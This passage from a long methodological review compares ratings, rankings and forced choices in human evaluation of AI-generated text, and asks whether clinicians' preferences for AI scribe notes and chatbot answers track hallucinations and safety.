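If H and E are both 1 and the texts differ a lot, with V at 10, the shares are 0.83 for ratings and 0.91 for comparisons. If V is 1 instead, the shares are 0.33 and 0.50, so comparisons have a much bigger advantage. If V is zero, both shares are zero, because the texts are equally good and there is no difference for raters to agree on. The model leaves out the information that raters lose by rounding their impressions to a grade or a choice.

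Even the best alpha in the table is far below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667. The workers weren't very consistent with themselves either. When 43 of them repeated 860 judgments a week later, their five-point ratings changed by 0.92 points on average. Picking at random from 3, 4 and 5 both times would give an average change of 0.89. The paper gives no such figure for best-worst scaling, so the retest doesn't show which method is more stable over time.

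These results don't apply directly to forced choice. With two texts, picking the best also picks the worst, so best-worst scaling becomes a forced choice. With four texts, the two picks give the order of five of the six possible pairs, while a forced choice gives the order of one.

### When the texts have nothing wrong with them

Steen and Markert compared rating with ranking and found that the better method depends on what workers are judging. They took 100 CNN/DM articles with five summaries each, four written by software and one by a person. Workers judged how coherent the summaries were in one experiment and how repetitive they were in another. Some workers rated each summary on a seven-point scale, and others ranked all five without ties. Each method had 60 workers in each experiment.

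For coherence, ranking had an alpha of 0.43, against 0.22 for ratings. For repetition, ratings had the higher alpha, at 0.27 against 0.18. Most summaries got the top score for repetition because they contained little of it. Some workers complained that such summaries were hard to rank, and Steen and Markert suspect that workers often ordered them arbitrarily.

This looks like the opposite of the CNN/DM result for factual accuracy, where most summaries also had high ratings but choices were more reliable. One explanation is that the CNN/DM summaries differed in accuracy by less than one grade. The high split-half reliability of best-worst scaling supports this, because separate groups of workers wouldn't keep favouring the same systems if they were guessing, but they could have been favouring a system's style, which would be just as repeatable. Another difference is that workers using best-worst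 scaling didn't have to put the middle two summaries in order.

Forced choice should therefore help most when both clinical notes contain errors that would get the same grade, such as two different wrong doses, and least when both are error-free. Researchers who expect most notes to be error-free would do better to use ratings, or at least to allow ties.

### Evidence from translators and art experts

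In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the translators marked errors with one translation in view, then with two. They also gave graded preferences between pairs without marking anything. To compare the three methods, the researchers reduced every judgment to better, equal or worse.

| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
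| Chinese to English, alpha | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German, alpha | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Chinese to English, ties | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| English to German, ties | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Choosing between two translations without marking errors barely improved agreement over judging one translation at a time. The only large improvement came when the German translators marked errors with both versions in view. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, whereas someone who only chooses must weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. The same could be true of clinicians, which would be easy to test by asking them to highlight each hallucination before choosing the worse note.

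Side-by-side reading also seems to have exposed errors that the translators had missed earlier. In a sample of 50 passages by one Chinese-to-English system, the researchers found many accuracy errors that translators had marked only when they saw two versions. However, the translators did the one-at-a-time work in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so they may have caught more errors because they had become more experienced.

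In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for comparisons. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared pairs of paintings, with ties allowed. W averaged 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Split-half reliability, which here measured how similarly two groups of experts ranked the paintings, was 0.836 for the comparisons and 0.757 for the ratings.

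Five experts ranking at random would average a W of 0.2, so the difference is easier to judge as the average correlation between two experts' rankings, which is about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, though the researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal.

The researchers then combined the two methods. For anchors, they chose paintings at different levels of the scale whose ratings varied little between experts. The comparisons determined the order of the paintings, and the anchors tied that order to the 1-to-5 scale. The researchers calculated the final scores with two models, whose results differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without.

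A study of hallucinations could do the same, with Note B from the parking example anchoring the bottom of the severity scale and a note with a fatal overdose anchoring the top. Raters would compare the remaining notes with these and with each other, which would show which notes are worse and roughly how dangerous they are. Nobody seems to have tried this with clinical hallucinations. Comparing may also help less with notes than with paintings, because raters can check errors in notes against a source.

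### Clinicians who agreed on labels but not on rankings

The textbook study by Colelough and colleagues suggests the opposite. In its second experiment, clinicians saw a question, a reference answer and answers from eight language models in random order. They ranked the eight answers from best to worst and labelled each one "Good", "Okay" or "Bad". Two clinicians judged the answers to each of 2,287 questions.

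The average tau between two clinicians' rankings was between 0.06 and 0.18, depending on the type of question. This means two clinicians put only 53% to 59% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper describes agreement on the labels as substantial, with weighted kappas between 0.57 and 0.61.

The kappas appear to be the share of labels that matched, with no correction for chance, because the standard deviation for all four types of question is exactly what a list of zeros and ones with the same average would have. For example, one type has an average of 0.613 and a standard deviation of 0.487. With three labels, two clinicians who use them in similar proportions will match at least a third of the time by chance. Correcting for this would put plain kappa at about 0.4 or lower, and perhaps close to zero if most answers were "Good".

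The poor agreement on rankings is more certain, and the task probably explains much of it. Ranking eight answers means putting 28 pairs in order, and all eight models had similar average ranks, so the clinicians may have had to separate many equally good answers. They also ranked overall quality, so two clinicians who agreed about the errors could still disagree about the ranking. This is a good reason not to ask clinicians to rank eight similar texts, but it doesn't show that they would disagree as much about which of two notes has the more dangerous error.

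The five busiest annotators did agree on how the eight models ranked overall. Each annotator's ranking had a tau above 0.82 with the combined ranking, although the combined ranking included that annotator's own judgments.

### Two verdicts on the same rating scale

Clinical studies also differ on how far raters agree. Palm and colleagues studied 97 visits and concluded that reviewers' agreement on the modified PDQI-9 was mostly high. Average r_WG ranged from 0.68 in cardiology to 0.88 in orthopaedics. The lowest value for any criterion was 0.48, for the organisation of cardiology notes.

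These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Most average scores were around 4, and two reviewers choosing at random between 4 and 5 would have had a higher r_WG than the average in four of the five specialties. The reviewers surely weren't choosing at random, but r_WG can't show that they agreed about which notes were better.

The r_WG for whether a note contained a hallucination was 0.94. How much agreement this represents depends on the variance the researchers expected from random answers, which the paper doesn't give for the yes-or-no question. If they used 0.25, the correct value for two options, the reviewers agreed on at least 94% of notes. If they kept the value of 2 from the five-point scale, the reviewers may have disagreed on about 24% of notes. Kappa would then be only about 0.37, because reviewers reported hallucinations in about a quarter of all reviews.

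Suki, which employed the study's lead author, has since published a white paper that is much more critical of PDQI-9. The paper, Gupta's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, covers 84 paired notes written by two versions of the company's software in four specialties. It reports that reviewers couldn't agree on what counts as a hallucination, that even their accuracy scores were unreliable, and that their consistency depended on which version wrote the note. A data-formatting bug had at first hidden the worst disagreement.

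Suki's *The broken ruler* (2026), a blog post about the same work, says that two reviewers agreed "no more often than they would have by flipping a coin". It gives no coefficients, so this could mean 50% agreement, which would be well above chance on a five-point scale, or a kappa of zero. If most notes had no hallucinations, the kappa paradox could also explain some of the poor results.

The white paper comes from a vendor, Suki, which has a commercial interest in its conclusion. The company is exploring its own scoring method and plans a larger study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality*. Still, reviewers plausibly do need a clearer definition of hallucination, as the white paper argues. Bologna and colleagues found higher agreement on correctness for single sentences, which supports the white paper's call for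 checking smaller units. But Suki tested only ratings, not forced choice. Reviewers who can't agree on what a hallucination is would probably also disagree about which of two notes has the worse one.

### What each method costs

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues timed 20 people at the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany as they judged eight short texts by four older language models. Five people used each of four methods. The researchers then estimated how many raters each method would need to detect differences between the texts, and what those raters would cost at €12 an hour.

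| Method | Average time per rater | Projected raters | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 26 minutes | 13 | €69 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 33 minutes | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 minutes | 153 | €1,170 |
| Comparing every pair | 61 minutes | 187 | €2,297 |

Comparing every pair took longest because eight texts make 28 pairs. With ten criteria, raters answered 280 questions, or one every 13 seconds. People using the five-point scale spent longer on each question, about 20 seconds, but answered only 80. Three of the five people who compared pairs found it tedious or exhausting, and some participants resorted to skimming.

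The difference in time is believable, but the projected costs are much less so. Comparing pairs took 2.3 times as long as rating, and its projected cost is 33 times as high because the researchers estimated that it would also need 187 raters instead of 13. They based those estimates on the differences that five people per method happened to find.

In a simple comparison of two texts, 13 raters would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, and 187 would be enough for about 0.2. But an estimate from five raters has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the gap between 13 and 187 could be due to chance differences between the people in each group. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that five people per method are too few for meaningful comparisons between the models, and that they didn't test the methods' reliability.

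Other studies found smaller differences in cost, or that choosing was cheaper. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing between translations costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, though marking every error is much more work than giving a grade. In the study of factual consistency, a block of 20 summaries usually took about 20 minutes, and workers earned $5 per block with either method, so the more reliable results from best-worst scaling on CNN/DM cost no more. Steen and Markert found that ranking took less working time to give reliable results for coherence, while rating took less for repetition.

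Raters of clinical notes may spend most of their time reading the source record. If a physician needs eight minutes to read a patient's record and two minutes to read each note, two independent ratings by different physicians take 20 minutes. One physician who sees both notes side by side needs only 12, because they read the record once. This saving comes from showing the notes together, so it would be almost as large if the physician graded both notes instead of choosing between them.

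With four scribes, comparing all six pairs in separate sessions would take 72 minutes per patient, and rating each note independently would take 40 minutes. Asking the physician to pick the best and worst of four notes shown together would take about 16 minutes, if the physician can keep all four in mind.

Steen and Markert found that a fixed budget for comparing systems is better spent on having each rater judge different documents than on having three people judge the same ones. Using very few raters is also risky. In their simulations, when three people judged all 100 documents and the researchers used an ordinary t-test, about 40% of studies found a difference between equally good systems, instead of the expected 5%. The test treated every judgment as independent, although each rater's preference for one system affected a third of them. A model that accounts for raters' preferences prevents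 the excess false positives, but with so few raters it will often miss real differences.

A study can't measure agreement if each note is judged only once. A reasonable compromise is to have every physician judge a small shared set of notes, including some with known errors, and to divide the remaining notes among them.

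## Why choices and ratings of the same texts disagree

When people both rate texts and choose between them, their ratings and choices often don't match. Researchers who convert ratings into wins and losses to avoid a round of comparisons assume that they would. They assume, plausibly, that a physician who gives one note a 4 for severity and another a 1 would pick the first as the worse note.

The conversion assumes that raters judge the same quality in both tasks, that they give each factor contributing to it the same weight in both, and that the scale is fine enough to register the difference between the texts. It also assumes that raters would give the same answer if they were asked the same question again.

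Some studies don't ask about the same quality in the choice and the ratings. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, evaluators chose the better of two answers about a heart disease, one from a chatbot and one from a cardiologist. The evaluators who were cardiologists also graded each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and three other qualities, but not on overall quality. These cardiologists could choose the answer they graded lower on accuracy without contradicting themselves, because they may have preferred it for another quality.

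Using the same word in both tasks doesn't guarantee that raters judge the same thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. "Worse" is ambiguous too, since a rater who thinks of harm would choose Note A and one who counts errors would choose Note B.

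### Five hundred pairs judged both ways

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested the conversion on 500 pairs of answers that Alpaca-7B, a small language model, gave to general instructions. Thirteen online workers rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgments of each item by rounding the average rating to a whole number or taking the majority choice.

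| | Choices: equal | Choices: first better | Choices: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: first better** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: second better** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2), so the paper's headline is that ratings and choices disagree about 60% of the time. In most of these disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. Both produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and it was the same winner in about two-thirds of those.

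If the ratings and choices were unrelated, they would still match on about 33% of pairs by chance (0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371) and disagree on 67%, compared with the observed 60%. The 60% figure therefore exaggerates how often the methods contradict each other, but the link between them is weak, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.11.

Some of the mismatched ties come from how the study defined a tie. An answer rated 5, 5 and 6 (average 5.33) ties with one rated 4, 5 and 5 (average 4.67) because both averages round to 5. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, so most answers shared three grades. The workers who made choices saw a note next to the "equal" option telling them to use it sparingly. It isn't surprising that the ratings produced more ties (41%) than the choices did (31%).

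The ratings and choices also came from different people. Zhao and colleagues cite the study as if the same people had done both tasks, which would make it much stronger evidence that the method changes people's judgments. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority choice of the other three, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so the ratings predicted the majority choice about as well as another person's choice did. The comparison isn't exact, because pooled ratings should vary less than one worker's choices. Still, much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between people and from random error.

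### How often raters disagree with themselves

A rater's grades and choices can disagree often even when the rater applies the same standard to both. In the threshold example, text B is more severe than text A by 0.5σ. Suppose one rater grades both texts and on another day chooses the worse one, judging the same quality with the same weights. If the random errors are independent, the two grades will tie 62% of the time, agree with the choice 21% of the time and contradict it 17% of the time.

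A finer scale would make the grades and the choice agree more often, but even with so many grades that ties never happened, they would agree only 54% of the time. If the gap between the texts were 2σ, agreement would be 86%.

People often prefer one of two texts that received the same rating. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a collection of chatbot answers that people both rated and compared, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) recommends starting with ratings to find the good candidates, then shifting towards comparisons to rank the closest ones. A hospital could use the same sequence to find the worst notes, by grading every note for harm and then comparing only those with the worst grades.

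*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, gives an idea of how inconsistent human raters are. Ten people compared pairs of answers side by side and repeated the task three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". About four in ten slight preferences disappeared or reversed, even though the people, texts and method were the same.

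In the closest repeat of the 2023 experiment, the same people used both methods. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 participants in a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers. Two participants judged each pair, rating the answers separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choosing between them or stating no preference. The same person's ratings and choices matched 60% of the time and favored opposite answers about 12% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.50, compared with about 0.2 when calculated with the same formula from the 2023 study's table.

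Using the same raters appears to have clearly improved agreement, although the texts also differed. But two different people using the same method agreed 54% of the time with ratings and 59% with choices. Changing the method therefore reduced agreement about as much as changing the person did. The two tasks may measure different things, as Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest, but nobody in the study repeated the same task, so the study can't separate an effect of the method from raters' ordinary inconsistency.

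They also found that the pairs people disagreed about under one method were mostly not the pairs they disagreed about under the other (the correlation was 0.2). Random error would also produce that pattern. A study of clinical notes could settle whether random error explains it by having each physician grade some notes twice, compare some pairs twice and do both tasks for the rest.

### Is it the display or the answer format?

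Separate ratings and side-by-side choices differ in both what raters see and how they answer. In a follow-up, Bansal and colleagues changed only the display, showing workers two answers together but still asking them to rate each from 1 to 7. The researchers converted each pair of ratings into a win or a tie, and the results disagreed with those from separate ratings on 58% of 500 comparisons.

| Methods compared | What differs | Disagreement |
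|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings and choices | Display and answer format | 59.4% |
| Separate ratings and ratings made together | Display only | 58% |
| Ratings made together and choices | Answer format only | Not measured |
| Two rounds of separate ratings | Nothing | Not measured |

The answer format can't explain the 58% disagreement, because it was the same both times. Without the two missing figures, the small difference between 58% and 59.4% doesn't show that the display causes almost all of the disagreement and the format almost none. If two rounds of separate ratings would also have disagreed on 58% of pairs, the display would explain none of that 58%.

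That is plausible. One worker's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. When one answer had a higher pooled rating than the other, the gap was typically only about 1.3 to 1.6 points.

A translation study by Song and colleagues gives somewhat better evidence that display affects judgments, because it used the same translators throughout. Their judgments matched least between marking errors in one translation at a time and choosing between two side by side, methods that differ in both display and format. The two side-by-side methods matched each other better, partly because they produced ties at similar rates.

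Psychologists have separated the two effects more cleanly. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, call the display the "evaluation mode" and the kind of answer the "evaluation scale". In the gambling experiments in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people preferred riskier gambles when they saw them separately and safer ones when they saw them together. This pattern was the same whether they chose a gamble or put a price on it.

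The answer format can also reverse a preference by itself. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which all participants saw the same products side by side. Those asked to choose between products favoured cheaper ones, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while those asked to rate how likely they were to buy each product favoured more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. So researchers can't assume that ratings will match choices, even when people see the options side by side.

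### Why comparing changes the weights

A number can be hard to judge without something to compare it with. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) describes an experiment in which students said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in a language called KY. The other had mediocre grades and had written 70. The students knew what good grades were, but few knew whether 10 programs was a lot. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both offered more to the experienced candidate, $33,200 compared with $31,200.

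Hsee attributes the reversal to comparison giving extra weight to features that are hard to judge alone. If so, explaining those features should make the reversal disappear. Hsee and colleagues report a test with two CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. Some people also learned the range of distortion on the market, so they could tell whether a figure was good.

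| Average price people would pay | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| No range given, seen separately | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen separately | $222 | $177 |

People who were given the range valued the clearer player more, whether they saw one player or both. Without the range, people who saw both still valued the clearer one more, but people who saw only one valued it more if it was the larger one.

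Nobody seems to have tested this with clinical hallucinations, so what follows about Notes A and B is inference. An invented penicillin allergy looks normal in a note, and a hurried rater who sees only Note A may never check it. Note B doesn't mention an allergy, so a rater who sees both notes is likely to notice the difference, check the transcript and raise Note A's severity grade from 1 to 4, which would be more accurate.

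Comparing the notes side by side could also draw attention to the wrong details. Few people know whether a 400-word visit note is long, but anyone can see which of two notes is longer. Note B's remarks about gardening and parking might make it seem friendlier and more thorough, or more padded. Hsee's theory predicts that people comparing notes will give extra weight to whatever is hard to judge in a single note, whether or not it matters to the patient.

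An example from Bansal and colleagues shows how choices and ratings might disagree. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules, and both answers broke some of them. Workers who rated the answers separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mainly for breaking rules. Most of those who compared the answers chose the second, and one explained that it "manages to make a riddle out of it". The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which accuracy matters more in comparisons. One example can't show which tendency is more common, and different people did the two tasks.

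The people judging CD players could see the distortion figure but didn't know how bad it was. A physician who spots a false allergy knows it's dangerous without seeing another note, but spotting it is difficult and depends on attention and on checking the source. Comparing two notes doesn't make the error easier to spot if both contain it, as they might if two versions of the same software wrote them.

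For errors that raters do spot, a scale with a description and an example for each grade should work like the range of distortion figures, by helping raters judge how bad an error is compared with others they might see. If the theory applies here, grades on such a scale should match choices more often than grades on a scale with words only at the ends.

Raters who judge texts separately can also penalise a useful text for a small flaw. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. Similarly, a rater might mark down a thorough note for one misplaced remark about parking, then prefer it to a shorter, cleaner note after seeing which findings that note left out. Comparing the notes is the better way to judge overall usefulness.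 However, a false allergy can make a thorough note unsafe, although a few broken dishes leave the rest of a set usable.

Hsee and colleagues think that seeing options together is usually better for finding the most valuable one, but that judging them separately may be better when people will experience the option alone. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, questions whether either method is reliable. The next doctor will read only one version of the note, so separate reading is a more realistic test of whether a reader would notice an error. To judge how dangerous the error is, raters should have everything that helps them find it, including the source and perhaps a second note.

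### When the method changes which system wins

Disagreement about individual texts often averages out, and Song and colleagues got stable rankings of translation systems from all three set-ups.

Rankings can still differ because an average rating uses every grade a model receives, while a vote count records only how often it was the favourite. In *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, six evaluators graded six models' answers to 50 questions about heart disease and named a favourite model for each question. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o came first, second and third by both measures. DeepSeek came fourth by average grade, at 3.79 out of 5, but last by preference, with 9 of 300 votes. Claude had a lower average grade (3.72) but more votes (22).

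Choices and ratings can disagree without anyone having changed their mind. A model that always comes second gets a good average rating but no votes, while an erratic model can win votes with its best answers. Claude's ratings did vary more than DeepSeek's. Counting votes can't identify the steadier model, which a hospital would usually want for safety.

Whether people choose between answers or rate them can also affect how much a system seems to improve with training. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices. Each scoring model picked the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B, and the researchers compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model on 553 instructions. When people judged by choosing, the system trained on choices beat the OpenAI model 45.1% of the time and the one trained on ratings 39.2%. When people judged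 by rating, the system trained on ratings did better.

The paper concludes that each evaluation method favours the system trained with that method. The human evidence is weaker for ratings than for choices, because the lead under ratings was only 0.7 percentage points, and a win rate from 553 instructions has a margin of error of about four points either way. The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge and the researchers used a different scoring model. The system trained on ratings led by 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings, and the one trained on choices led by 47.3% to 43.9% under choices.

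A company that trains a scribe on clinicians' choices and tests it with more choices could therefore overestimate how much safer its notes have become. If clinicians favour fluent notes when comparing, training will make the notes more fluent, which will raise their test scores. The company could check for this by grading a sample of the new notes separately for harm, against the transcript.

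## Whether clinicians' preferences track errors and harm

A hospital choosing between two scribes could ask its clinicians which notes they prefer, and this would also test safety if clinicians reliably preferred the note with the less harmful errors. In some studies, preference and accuracy go together. Emergency physicians in the study by Golchini and colleagues preferred GPT-4o's one-sentence summary in 50 of 99 cases and the original physician's in 38, and they also rated GPT-4o's summaries more accurate (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5). In the textbook study by Colelough and colleagues, models that hallucinated less tended to get higher usefulness ratings (ρ = −0.71 across eight models, p = 0.058).

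In Palm and colleagues' study, by contrast, reviewers preferred the scribe's notes 47% of the time and the physicians' notes 39%, although they reported hallucinations in more of the scribe's notes (31% against 20%). These totals don't show that anyone preferred a note with a hallucination, because reviewers found none in 69% of the scribe's notes, and the 47% they preferred could all have been among those. Preferences also varied widely between reviewers. One obstetrics reviewer preferred the physician's note for 88% of visits, while one cardiology reviewer preferred the scribe's for 70%. A single physician wrote all the comparison notes in each specialty, so reviewers may partly have been judging that physician's style.

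To find out whether clinicians prefer unsafe texts, researchers need choices and safety scores for the same pairs.

### Choices and safety scores for the same answers

Clinicians using the MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) platform see two answers to a medical question or case, without knowing which models wrote them, and choose the better one. They also score each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness. A score of −1 means the answer has notable problems and could mislead someone, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading.

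Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Preferred, Not Safer* that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety. They analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians, covering 13 models, and counted any score of −1 or below as a failure.

Clinicians liked two 2025 models best, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and liked them about equally. Their Bradley–Terry scores (0.82 and 0.73) imply that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini about 52% of the time. But GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, two and a half times as often as Gemini (7.2%).

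However, the models didn't all answer the same cases. A model that gets harder cases will have a higher failure rate, though preference scores are less affected because each choice is between two answers to the same case. Clinicians gave failing harmlessness scores to 1.4% of answers in reproductive health and 31.2% in pathology, so two equally safe models could have very different failure rates if one answered more pathology questions. The hardest cases involved reading electrocardiograms, where 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. Those cases can't explain the gap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because neither model answered them, but other differences in the cases might.

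The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, which readers should probably ignore. If "preference" means the preference score, the preferred models failed less often, which would contradict the paper's argument. If it means rank, with 1 as the best, the preferred models failed more often. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, the correlation between preference score and failure rate is −0.06, which is close to zero and supports neither reading. With so few models, the margin of error runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the table can't rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

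The text also describes some of the most preferred models as having negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy, but the only negative average in the table is for the accuracy of QwenVL Max, which came ninth in preference.

### When clinicians gave the two answers different scores

Individual votes are better evidence than totals for whole models, because the two answers in each vote respond to the same case. The researchers had complete data for 5,168 votes, about a fifth of all votes. The table compares the scores of the answers clinicians chose with the scores of those they rejected.

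| | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower | Agreement when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

Elhassan and colleagues define the "safety contradiction rate" as the share of votes in which the chosen answer scored lower. They add ties to get the "safety non-informativeness rate", which is 46.0% for harmlessness. They emphasise that the choice carried no positive signal about safety in any of these votes.

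Nearly all of that 46.0% consists of ties, though. When clinicians gave two answers different harmlessness scores, they chose the safer one 93% of the time.

The ties might mean that clinicians didn't care about safety and chose based on style, that the answers were equally safe, or that the scale was too coarse to show a small difference.

A scale like this should produce many ties. For example, if 35% of answers scored +2, 40% +1, 15% 0 and 10% −1, the average would be close to those in the study, and two scores picked at random would match nearly a third of the time. Two answers to the same case, scored by the same person, should match more often, so a tie rate of 42% doesn't suggest indifference.

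The paper doesn't report how many of the tied pairs were equally good and how many were equally dangerous. It also doesn't report how often clinicians chose the failing answer when only one of the two had failed, which is what a hospital would most want to know. Researchers could test for indifference by asking clinicians which answer in each tied pair is safer. If these judgments matched the clinicians' original choices no more often than chance, the clinicians probably chose based on style or something else other than safety.

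The 93% is probably too high an estimate of how well choices track safety, because the same clinician made the choice and gave the scores. Someone who likes an answer may score it generously on everything. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, saw a similar effect when they showed online workers some responses that belonged to a different question. The workers marked these as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Clinicians in MOOVE had relatively low agreement on accuracy, so one clinician's choices would probably match another's scores less often than the table suggests.

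### How the preferred system can be the more dangerous one

Even if clinicians always rejected the more dangerous text, they could still prefer the more dangerous system overall. Suppose Scribe X makes a dangerous error in 30 of 1,000 notes and Scribe Y in 10, never on the same visit. Clinicians always notice the error and choose the other note. When both notes are safe, they choose X's 55% of the time. They would then choose X's note for 538 of the 1,000 visits.

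X wins 528 of the 960 comparisons in which both notes are safe and all 10 in which Y made a dangerous error, for a total of 538 out of 1,000. It loses the 30 in which it made a dangerous error itself. No clinician made a bad choice, yet X comes out ahead with three times as many dangerous errors as Y.

Elhassan and colleagues are therefore right that nobody should treat a preference ranking as a safety ranking. But the reason may be that dangerous errors are too rare to decide most votes, rather than that clinicians overlook them in favour of polished writing. A preference ranking reveals less about these errors the rarer they are.

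### Did presentation matter more than safety?

The researchers also tried to predict clinicians' choices from the differences between the two answers. One regression used only the scores for accuracy and harmlessness. Another used length and the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness, which the paper calls the "surface signal". They measured how well each regression worked with a statistic called McFadden's pseudo-R²:

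R² = 1 − ℓ/ℓ₀

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the choices under the regression, and ℓ₀ is their log-likelihood if every choice were a coin toss. A value of 0 means the features don't help predict choices, and a value of 1 would mean they predict every choice with certainty.

The safety scores alone gave 0.551, the surface features gave 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731. Whether an answer included a refusal to help or advice for the patient to seek care made almost no difference (0.0002).

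This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that surface features outweigh safety. The difference between 0.551 and 0.588 is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. The two sets of features also overlap in most of what they predict. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the pseudo-R² by only 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by only 0.14.

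Completeness isn't really a surface feature in medicine, either. An answer about chest pain that doesn't say when to call an ambulance could kill someone. Clarity can also matter if a patient has to follow dosing instructions. Of the three features, only length is clearly superficial, and the paper doesn't show how well length alone predicts choices.

The surface features did better than the safety scores in all five specialties that the researchers analysed separately, most clearly in urology. This makes the overall result less likely to be due to chance, but what "surface" means is still unclear.

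### Reversing votes that contradict the scores

Elhassan and colleagues propose a corrected ranking. If a clinician chose answer A but scored answer B higher for harmlessness or accuracy, they count the vote as a win for B and then recalculate the Bradley–Terry scores.

The correction noticeably changed the order of the models, although it would reverse at most 6.1% of the votes with complete data (4.0% for harmlessness plus 2.1% for accuracy). A few reversals can change the order of closely matched models. If one model beats another in 53 of 100 votes and the correction reverses six of those wins, the first model loses 47 to 53.

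When a clinician's choice and scores conflict, the method treats the scores as correct. That is plausible if good writing swayed the clinician towards a dangerous answer. But the rule treats even a one-point difference as decisive. Suppose answer A scores +2 for accuracy and +1 for harmlessness, while answer B scores −2 for accuracy and +2 for harmlessness. A clinician would sensibly choose A, yet B wins under the rule as described. Reversing a vote only when one answer fails and the other passes would avoid this.

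A bigger limitation is that the method changes nothing when clinicians' choices already agree with the scores. In the example with two scribes, no clinician chose the more dangerous note, so the method would reverse no votes and X would still rank first. The method also leaves votes unchanged when the scores are tied, so a model can gain from beating another dangerous answer. A hospital would learn more from the models' failure rates, provided every model had answered the same cases.

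### Confident errors are harder to notice

If a clinician misses an error, their choice and scores can agree and both be wrong. Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes people more likely to miss errors. They asked five language models from 2023 to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides while sounding either authoritative or unsure of the topic. Online workers then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

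| Style | Outputs in which workers reported a factual error | Outputs in which researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

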